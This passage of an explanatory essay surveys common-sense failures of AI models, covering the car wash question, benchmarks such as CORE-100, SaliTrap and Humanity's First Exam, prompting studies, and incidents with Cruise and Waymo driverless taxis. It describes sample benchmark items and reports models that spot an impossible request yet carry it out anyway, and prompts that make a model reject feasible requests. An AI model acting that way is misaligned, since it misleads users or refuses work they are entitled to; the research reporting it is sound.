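Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, says the models that fail are typically small or have extended "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly fit this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, while the ordinary version was never right. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, was right every time.

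Danilevsky adds that the question no longer works as a test, because models have learned it from the web. IBM gives no measurements to support this. If she is right, a correct answer may now reflect training data contamination.

### The effect of distance

Even without contamination, the answer "drive" is ambiguous evidence, as *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model may have recognised that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may have learned that driving is the safe answer to any walk-or-drive question. Telling these apart requires a question in which the car doesn't have to be there. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, should walk, and a model that always favours driving will get this wrong.

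In their first experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance. They used seven models with published weights, so they could read off exact probabilities instead of sampling answers. For each prompt they calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive s means the model favours walking, and a value of 2.3 means odds of ten to one. Li and colleagues calculated s at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The right answer for the coffee shop depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always to drive. They argue that if the constraint determined the model's answer, the car wash curve would be flat and below zero.

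The curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower. It was not flat for any of the seven models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for car wash at 10 m | Average shift, all distances | Car wash answer becomes "drive" at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
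| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, the odds in favour of walking are about 4,400 to one for coffee and 130 to one for the car wash. The purpose of the trip cuts the odds by a factor of more than 30, but the model still strongly favours walking. This preference weakens as the distance grows, until the model favours driving at 2 kilometres. It behaves as if the need to bring the car could be weighed against the distance, when that need should make the distance irrelevant. GPT-OSS-120B is right at every distance because its initial preference for walking is weak enough to be reversed by a shift slightly smaller than Qwen3-32B's.

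Li and colleagues got similar curves for filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 across the three errands and seven models.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. The shift also varies with distance. For Qwen3-8B, it is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. A falling curve isn't necessarily a fault, either. Someone who fully understood the constraint might still be surer about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres, if only because the speaker could have another plan. These objections don't affect the result for the six failing models, because their curves start on the wrong side of zero.

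The experiment also measures only an immediate answer, because the models wrote no reasoning first. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six phrasings of the car wash question, but in Opper's trial, where it had to write its reasons, it was right in only one of ten runs. The wording and format differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the probabilities don't reliably predict what a model will write.

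In some cases, most models followed the hidden constraint despite the cue. Five of six chose correctly at every price when the cue was the low price of a shop that could not provide the service. Four of six chose correctly at every distance when the cue was the short distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase.

### Where models miss the constraint

To measure how common such mistakes are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday prompts. Each prompt combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of constraint. A *presence* constraint requires something to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. The other four concern whether the chosen means can do the job (nobody can carry a sofa home on foot), whether a precondition fails (the car has a flat tyre), whether the place offers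 the service, and whether a missing step or a closing time rules out the plan.

On the prompts with an active constraint, 14 models averaged 84.2 per cent accuracy. They averaged 61.5 per cent on presence constraints and between 81.7 and 93.3 per cent on the other kinds. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 per cent as the cue weakened, for example from a car wash 50 metres from the front door to one two miles away.

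HOB also includes versions without the constraint, and most models did worse on these. But the rewriting changed too much else. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked were similar enough to isolate the effect of the constraint.

### Couch or lamp

They therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of scenarios that differ only in the fact that matters. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a person can carry a lamp. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. Other collections of such puzzles, including BrainBench, score each question separately.

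Human raters checked the scenarios before any model was tested on them. Five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators judged each version. At least four had to prefer the same action, and the edit had to reverse that preference. Two more people checked that nothing else had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. Li and colleagues lowered their standard for natural wording because the original one would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria.

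These checks largely answer the complaint about vague questions, but they may also have eliminated the question that started the debate. HOB labels its car wash scenario A1-001, a label that also appears in the list of scenarios that failed validation even after a rewrite. Li and colleagues do not give the reason, so the scenario may have failed because of a problem with the version without the constraint, rather than disagreement about whether to drive.

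Let C be the action that the constraint requires, such as driving. The probability that a model chooses C is p_A when the constraint is active and p_R when the edit has removed it. Li and colleagues define selectivity as

S = p_A − p_R

and balanced accuracy as (1 + S)/2. A perfect model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so both measures equal 1. A model that always chooses C has p_A = p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

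Claude Opus 4.6 chose C every time the constraint applied, so p_A is 1.00. It also chose C in 18 per cent of its answers when the constraint was gone. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is 1.82/2 = 0.91. A test with only active constraints would have given it a perfect score. In general, such a test overstates balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two error rates, here (0.18 − 0)/2 = 0.09.

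The table gives results for all ten models, each of which answered every prompt seven times. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios with presence constraints.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | p_A, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
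| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Pairing also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on active constraints but fourth in selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

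Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, though the gap is small for the most selective of them. For three of the nine, the margin of error includes the raters' score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' score is somewhat inflated because they kept the scenarios on which the raters agreed.

The models again missed presence constraints most often. On average, they chose C in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other kind of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem, but that conclusion fits some models better than others. Six of the ten missed presence constraints at least 15 per cent of the time, while two missed them only 4 per cent of the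 time and two never did. Li and colleagues collected the answers in July 2026, so the results do not cover later models.

### Carrying sand in a funnel

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied requests that cannot be carried out. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 such requests, each with numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. In one, a landscaper has to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel, carrying at most 8 kilograms per load. The request includes the walking pace, stride length and charge per trip, and the question is how many trips the job will take. The right response is to point out that the sand will run out of the funnel. Other requests involve paying at a supermarket with amusement park tokens, or studying to raise the score on an exam whose results are already out.

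A model gets credit only if it points out the problem and does not go on to do the task. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, earned credit in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, and eight models scored below 30 per cent. All 12 failed on the same 207 requests.

As Wu and colleagues note, these scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They kept a request only if it made a "solver" model fail. If the solver noticed the problem, another model disguised it better and the solver tried again. The four solvers, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 12 models tested. Selecting requests this way probably lowered every model's score, and the solvers' scores most, so the ranking is not a fair comparison either.

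Models often noticed the problem and did the task anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 per cent of the time after recognising the trap. But this figure is misleadingly high because it excludes the cases in which the model recognised the trap and declined. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early and declined in 27.1 per cent of all cases, and noticed it early but complied in 44.0 per cent, so it complied in 62 per cent of the cases in which it noticed early. The same calculation gives 20 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

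### Instructions that seem to help

If a model has the knowledge it needs, a better prompt might get the model to use it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the car wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. One set of instructions used STAR, a job interview framework that asks for the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Another supplied facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway.

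| Instructions | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

STAR helped more than the facts did, although it added no information. Jo attributes this to the model having to write down the task before it chose an action. In all 17 right answers, the task it wrote down was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it was about getting the person there. Jo also attributes the last five percentage points to the further background, but that is a difference of one answer.

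The benefit did not carry over to a working product. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, added the same framework to an interview-coaching program's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another, compared with all 100 runs with the original ten-line prompt. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply began "Short answer: Walk", then explained that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving.

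This explanation is plausible, because a model's later words depend on its earlier ones. But the prompts also differed in length, and the long one told the model to play a job candidate. Jo did not test these changes separately. The second study also did not include a run without instructions, so Sonnet 4.6 might have scored 100 out of 100 without STAR. Both studies used a single question whose right answer was always to drive.

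Wu and colleagues tested short instructions on all of SaliTrap. The most successful was to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the basic requirements of the task, and to stop if they did not. It raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4 to 42.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that simple prompting can substantially correct the fault, though even with the best prompt both models failed on more than 40 per cent of the requests.

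Li and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on CORE-100. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, an increase of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps. Half of the estimated effects were negative.

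Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the two benchmarks can detect. Every request in SaliTrap is infeasible, and Wu and colleagues describe no feasible versions for comparison. A model that correctly explained what was wrong with each request would score 100 per cent, even if it also found imaginary faults in feasible requests. In Li and colleagues' terms, SaliTrap measures p_A but not p_R. The best prompt raised GLM-5.1's p_A by about 31 percentage points. If it also increased the rate at which the model rejected feasible requests by the same amount, the model's selectivity would not have improved.

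Li and colleagues found something very similar on CORE-100 when they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most salient thing or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. Its accuracy on active constraints hardly changed, but the rate at which it applied absent constraints rose from 12 to 43 per cent.

Wu and colleagues' gains may still be real. Their best prompt tells the model to object only if a requirement is not met, and a capable model would probably not object that a bucket cannot hold sand. SaliTrap also left more room for improvement, with baselines of 26 and 13 per cent, whereas the four models in Li and colleagues' test already chose correctly on at least 87 per cent of active constraints. A fair test would replace the funnel with a bucket, leave the rest of the request unchanged and check whether the model now does the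 calculation.

Scoring would also need care. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model the original constraint along with each response, it marked 95 of 96 correct responses as wrong in cases where the constraint no longer applied. Given only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no errors. SaliTrap's grader receives an explanation of why each request is impossible, so feasible versions of the requests would need their own explanations.

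### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Wu and colleagues argue that models know the relevant facts but that the framing of the request suppresses that knowledge. They took cases in which four models had noticed a problem but complied anyway, and asked again in other ways. When one version presented the central claim alone, without the task or the figures, each of the four models gave a satisfactory answer at least 90 per cent of the time.

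These cases favoured the argument because the model had already mentioned the problem in its first answer. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on the harder cases, where the model never mentioned it. All the claims were also impossible, so the test could not show whether the models would have objected to possible ones too.

Jo's first study provides better evidence, though only for one question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs without instructions. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. The follow-up is a strong hint, but it doesn't mention that a car has to be at the car wash, so the model must have supplied that fact itself. STAR's success supports the same conclusion, because writing down the task could not have added knowledge the model lacked.

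For the car wash question, then, the model probably has the knowledge but fails to use it. But this cannot explain why models also apply constraints that are absent. A model that treats a lamp like a couch applies a fact about couches where it no longer matters. This is close to Bar-Hillel's problem of relevance. Telling a model to consider more preconditions may bring more facts into its reasoning, but the model still has to select the ones that apply.

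The word "suppression" also implies a process inside the model, but all of these experiments measure only its answers. To show that a model represents the constraint while recommending the walk, researchers would have to examine its internal activity. Li and colleagues suggest doing this with pairs like those in CORE-100, which differ almost only in the constraint.

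## Easy questions as exams: from GPT-3 to late 2026

### Stories for GPT-3 to finish

Such puzzles predate the car wash question. In August 2020, MIT Technology Review published a list of mistakes by GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, compiled by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. They wrote the beginnings of stories and let GPT-3 continue them. In one story, someone pours a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell the mixture because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a host wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half.

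A common reply was that a better prompt would have produced the right answer. Marcus and Davis themselves reported that GPT-3 called the juice safe when the prompt explained that only some mixtures are dangerous and offered both answers as options. They objected that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Later models handled such stories without special prompts, but Marcus and Davis answered that fixing known items proves little. The models may have succeeded only because those items were in their training data, and they may still fail new items of the same kind. Because Marcus and Davis had looked for items that would expose weaknesses, their list could not show how often GPT-3 went wrong.

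### Alice's brothers and sisters

One way to make a new test question is to change the numbers in an old one. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a problem called Alice in Wonderland. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

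Nezhurina and colleagues used four pairs of numbers, none above seven, and asked GPT-4 each version 60 times. It was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another. The pattern was the same whether the prompt encouraged careful thinking or allowed only a number as the answer. They then asked different questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. Models answered these control questions reliably, so neither the arithmetic nor the family vocabulary can explain the failures.

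A high score on one pair of numbers is not good evidence of understanding either. If Alice had three brothers and two sisters, a model that repeated the number of brothers would be right by luck.

Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better on average, but their scores still fluctuated. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the study does not show how the newer ones would do. One of its experiments supports Marcus and Davis's point about repairs. After Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on data from the same problem, it went from zero to strong performance on every version.

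### Exams made of easy questions

*SimpleBench* (2024) has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. According to an early version of its web page, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 per cent, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4 per cent by November 2025. A year later, the page's claim that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent, had been crossed out, as had the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle, so a newer model has presumably overtaken the human average.

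The human average is too imprecise for the exact moment a model overtakes it to matter. The gap between 81.9 and 83.7 per cent is fewer than four of the 200 questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a description of the test by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also reports that the nine people answered only some of the questions. If their scores typically differed from the average by ten points, the average would be uncertain by about three points.

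*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) made the car wash question into one of 20 categories, each with five questions built around a particular trap. One question is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. Another is whether someone whose internet is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3 per cent correctly in March 2026. The models averaged only 40 per cent both on questions like the one about the boat and on questions about what someone can see from a given position.

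Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not formally test any people on them. Without that test, it is unclear whether the three questions that no model ever answered correctly expose a blind spot that all the models share, as Tang believes, or are faulty. Even the question about the internet connection is open to dispute, since many people could google the steps on a phone.

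Tang also reports that extended thinking added about three points overall but made some categories worse, by as much as 26.7 points. These falls are weak evidence of "overthinking". Tang says each model answered every question ten times, but reports only 300 responses per model, or three per question. The category results fit three, because with five questions in a category, 26.7 per cent is four answers out of 15 but not a whole number out of 50. The largest fall is therefore four answers, which could come from just two questions.

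Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains new questions of the same kinds as AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 prompts, grouped into families of one "seed" question and three close variants. Each seed had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve, and a wrong answer had to seem absurd coming from a leading model. At least one of five models from early to mid-2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

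Because of the last requirement, the scores, like those on SaliTrap, do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The choice of questions also affects the human score. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, and that at least three of four raters had answered each seed correctly. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private to prevent contamination and is collecting new failures through a competition, which Kelly (2026) announced along with the exam in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

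*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make the inferences people make from a picture or a silent video. A model may have to work out whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man stops chasing a bus. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of review reduced them to 522. Reviewers rejected tasks that required only sharp eyesight or specialist knowledge, and tasks whose answers were debatable. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checks each answer against a list of required points. Two other companies' models agreed with its marking more than 95 per cent of the time.

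The table compares people with the best models. Each model score is for single attempts, not for being right every time.

| Exam | Material | People | Best reported model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | text | 83.7% | 81.9% (Claude Fable), apparently since overtaken |
| BrainBench | text | not tested | 80.3% (Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking) |
| Humanity's First Exam | text and images | 90.8% | 97.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
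| Humanity's Sixth Sense | images and video | 93.1% | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The best models have matched or passed ordinary people on SimpleBench and Humanity's First Exam. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the best models were still about 40 points behind people in October 2026, and most of the 25 models tested scored below 40 per cent. Astra scored 6.6 per cent when Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, so guessing from the wording explains little of its result.

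Some of the gap may reflect the annotators whose answers set the standard. The models did worst on social questions, and Guo and colleagues warn that their annotators may come from too narrow a range of backgrounds to be representative. They treat the results on emotions and intentions as agreement with the annotators, not as facts about the people shown. But the annotators' backgrounds cannot explain why Astra also scored 53.6 per cent on questions about objects and space, where people scored 94.9 per cent.

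### Right once and right every time

An exam can also ask each question several times and count it only if every answer is right. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and the attempts are independent, its probability of answering correctly k times in a row is pᵏ, which is lower than p unless p is 0 or 1. How far a model's consistency falls below its accuracy therefore depends on how its errors are distributed across the questions. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 90 per cent on 100 questions and answers each of them four times.

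| Where the errors fall | Accuracy | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|
| 90 questions always right, 10 always wrong | 90% | 90% |
| 80 questions always right, 20 right half the time | 90% | 81% |
| Every question right nine times in ten | 90% | 66% |

In the second row, each of the 20 uncertain questions has a 1/16 chance of being answered correctly all four times, so together they add only about one question to the 80.

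On BrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking had an accuracy of 80.3 per cent and a consistency (the share of questions it got right on all three attempts) of 74.0 per cent. If it had been equally likely to get every question right, its consistency would have been about 52 per cent. Most of its errors must therefore have come from questions that it got wrong repeatedly. GPT-4o Mini, a much weaker model, was less steady, with an accuracy of 39.7 per cent and a consistency of only 24 per cent.

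Humanity's First Exam has a stricter rule. A model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. This combines repetition with the kind of variation that Nezhurina and colleagues used. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first of 18 models, with credit for 92.4 per cent of the families. The top five averaged 85.8 per cent, although each answered at least 96 per cent of prompts correctly on single attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7 per cent and the weakest model 18.6 per cent.

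Astra's 92.4 per cent is better than it may look, because its errors were concentrated in about ten of the 136 families, with an average of four or five wrong answers out of 16 in each. If its errors had been independent, with each answer having a 97.8 per cent chance of being right, Astra would have earned credit for only about 70 per cent of the families. A developer can more easily find and investigate clustered errors, and a user who knows which kinds of question cause trouble can avoid them.

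The 92.4 per cent is not comparable with the raters' 90.8 per cent, which is for one attempt. Under the same independence assumption, people who are right 90.8 per cent of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only about 21 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be much higher, because people's errors also cluster in particular questions. Astra did better than the raters on single attempts, which are a fairer comparison.

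Consistency matters most when nobody checks the answers, because small risks of error add up over a long job, as they do over Cyc's long arguments. But an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. Kelly and colleagues left agents out so that the results would reflect the model alone.

### Seeing or reasoning?

Many of the remaining errors involve pictures, and their cause can be hard to find, as it is with clocks. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index published in April, reports that a leading model reads clocks with hands correctly only about half the time. This is far better than guessing, since a clock can show 720 different times to the minute, but it is poor for a model that solves graduate-level physics problems.

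To read a clock, a model must find the hands, tell them apart, estimate their angles and combine them into a time. At ten to three, the hour hand is at 85 degrees, five degrees short of the three. A model that rounds this to three and then adds the 50 minutes will answer ten to four. Its estimate of the angle is nearly right, and it could have corrected the error by reasoning that at ten to four the hour hand would be close to the four. Training data may also contribute to such errors. Exame notes that photographs of clocks on the internet tend to show only a few times, such as ten past ten, so a model may memorise familiar patterns without learning the rule. In one of the studies it describes, models had particular trouble with unusual dials and hands.

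In Humanity's First Exam, 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Faisal reports that the largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 per cent) and miscounted objects (23 per cent). Kelly and colleagues found that reasoning more before answering helped models much less with pictures than with text. This would be expected if models misperceive the pictures, because further written steps add no observations.

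Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attribute 53 per cent to perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faces, and 41 per cent to "latent inference", or failing to infer something the picture does not show, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5 per cent were errors in reasoning from facts the model had already established correctly. Some of the latent inference errors are failures of what most people would call common sense, rather than failures to see. Working out why a man has stopped running, for example, requires knowledge of buses and passengers.

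The boundary between the two categories is also debatable. Guo and colleagues count the most common single error, missing a decisive visual cue (21 per cent), as latent inference. Counting it as perception would raise perception's share to about 74 per cent. But a model may miss a cue because it fails to infer which details are relevant, in which case better perception would not help. Conversely, they count mistaking a person's role as perception, although a model that mistakes the manager for a customer may have perceived both people accurately.

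Experiments that change what a model can see provide better evidence than these labels. When Guo and colleagues took 500 frames from each video instead of 10, Astra's score on the video tasks rose by 17.9 points. They also ran models in harnesses that let them inspect the material again, for example by zooming in. On a subset of 388 tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent, and Astra reached 59.3 per cent. Across four combinations of model and harness, failures fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but cases in which a model mistook overlap in a flat image for alignment in space only fell from 102 to 101, since zooming in does not recover lost depth.

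These gains suggest that part of the problem is getting the right evidence. But Claude Opus 5 also wrote about 15 times as much reasoning in its harness as in a single pass, so the tools may not explain all of the gains. Without tools, more reasoning generally raised overall scores, but Astra's score on questions about past events fell by 14 points between two of the higher reasoning settings.

A more direct test would be to give the model an accurate written description of the scene and ask the same question. If it then answered correctly, it probably misperceived the scene the first time. But the description would have to include plenty of irrelevant detail, because mentioning only the decisive cue would do the hardest part of the task for the model.

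## Driverless taxis: autonomy on public roads

When an AI system drives a car, it matters a great deal whether it misperceived a scene or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis, as its former rival Cruise once did. Official and company reports on several of their failures give more detail about what went wrong than an exam score can.

### From sensors to steering

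A driverless taxi carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. *Perception* software combines the readings into a list of objects, classifies each one as a pedestrian, a van or a traffic cone, and tracks it. It also compares the readings with a map to work out which lane the car is in. *Prediction* software estimates where each object will go next, and *planning* software chooses a path and a speed. For example, if a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, the prediction software may predict that she will swing out to pass it, so the planning software slows the car. The cycle repeats many times a second. Errors carry forward, so if the list of objects is wrong, the planning software may choose a manoeuvre that doesn't suit the actual street.

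Waymo describes its system as "Level 4", which means that the car does all the driving and stops safely by itself if something fails, but only within set areas and conditions. In an ambiguous situation, the software can contact *remote assistance*, where a person elsewhere gives it information or advice. Typically, the person answers a question about the scene and the software continues driving.

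### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, examined the events using two reports Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

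Exponent did not blame the software for the first impact. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. The insurance publication Carrier Management (2024) adds that the car could not have predicted the accident and slowed slightly just before hitting her.

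The software then lost track of her. She had fallen mostly out of the lidar's view, except for her legs. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track her. It also classified the collision as a side impact and failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a side impact if nobody was in the way and the car was still out in traffic, but with a pedestrian there, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

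A human driver who had just seen a woman thrown in front of the car and felt the impact would have known that she might be underneath, even though she was out of sight. McCarthy tried to capture this kind of persistence with a default rule. Exponent's findings on the Cruise failure are about classification, tracking and location, which puts the fault mainly in perception rather than common sense. A more cautious rule, such as staying put whenever a tracked pedestrian vanishes at the moment of an impact, might still have prevented the dragging.

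California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged in a statement that one of the DMV's reasons was that, at a meeting the morning after the accident, the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Koopman reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

### Dark traffic lights

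On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars already had the right rule for dark traffic signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the day, explains that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to go, and so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for responses on streets that were already congested, which made the congestion worse.

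Remote assistance normally works with a limited staff because cars run into trouble at different times. A power cut is rare for any one car, but it affects the whole fleet at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask for help will wait 15 minutes.

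A human driver would probably have noticed that the shops and street lamps were dark too, and concluded that the power was out across the neighbourhood. After crossing one dark junction, the driver would have had no reason to ask anyone about the next. If Waymo's account is right, the fault lay in the rule for when to ask and in the company's judgement of how many requests might arrive at once, not in perception or the traffic rule.

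Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that it also promised a software update to let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests for remote help would shorten the queue, but the software would have to make more decisions correctly without human confirmation. According to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard to do if remote assistance treats each car separately.

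### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers must stop and wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety.

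Waymo's software had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the company changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule had not caused this problem before the new version, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

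Perception had worked in these cases, since the car was already yielding to the bus. The car failed because a faulty prediction caused one rule to override another. Logicians had faced the same problem with conflicting default rules. A human driver knows that children may be crossing, and that a bus with its stop arm out is not waiting for anyone to move. But Waymo's filing describes only a wrong priority between rules, which does not establish a wider lack of common sense.

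NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix, so no car had to go to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In a letter that NHTSA released, the district complained that five of them came after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars without the correction, since the installation took until 17 November, but this does not explain later cases. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and Education Week (2026) quotes the district's spokesperson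 as confirming that violations continued after the recall.

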